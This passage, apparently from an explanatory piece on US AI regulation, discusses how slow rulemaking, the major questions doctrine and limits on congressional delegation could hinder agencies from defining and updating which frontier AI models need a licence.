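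Regulations are also slow to change. A US agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If a rule had used AISI's Cooling Tower network as its test, a model could have passed that test before the comment period closed. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual waiting period for a rule on chip sales to China. But public comment gives companies and critics a chance to correct a bad definition.

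American courts could stop an agency from updating its definition of which AI models need a licence. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical law that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" under which a model needs one. For ten years, the department uses computing power as the condition. Then someone invents a kind of AI that reaches the same abilities with much less computing power, and the department adds a capability test. Under the "major questions" doctrine, a court could strike down the test by ruling that Congress never clearly authorised such an economically important change.

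Congress could prevent this by stating explicitly that the agency may define dangerous capabilities and revise the definition, including the kind of measure it uses. But a very broad authorisation would let unelected officials decide which models to regulate. Some commentators also expect the Supreme Court to become stricter about how much Congress can delegate. If it does, Congress might have to give the agency meaningful guidance on the definition, and legislators would then have to say for themselves what makes a capability dangerous.
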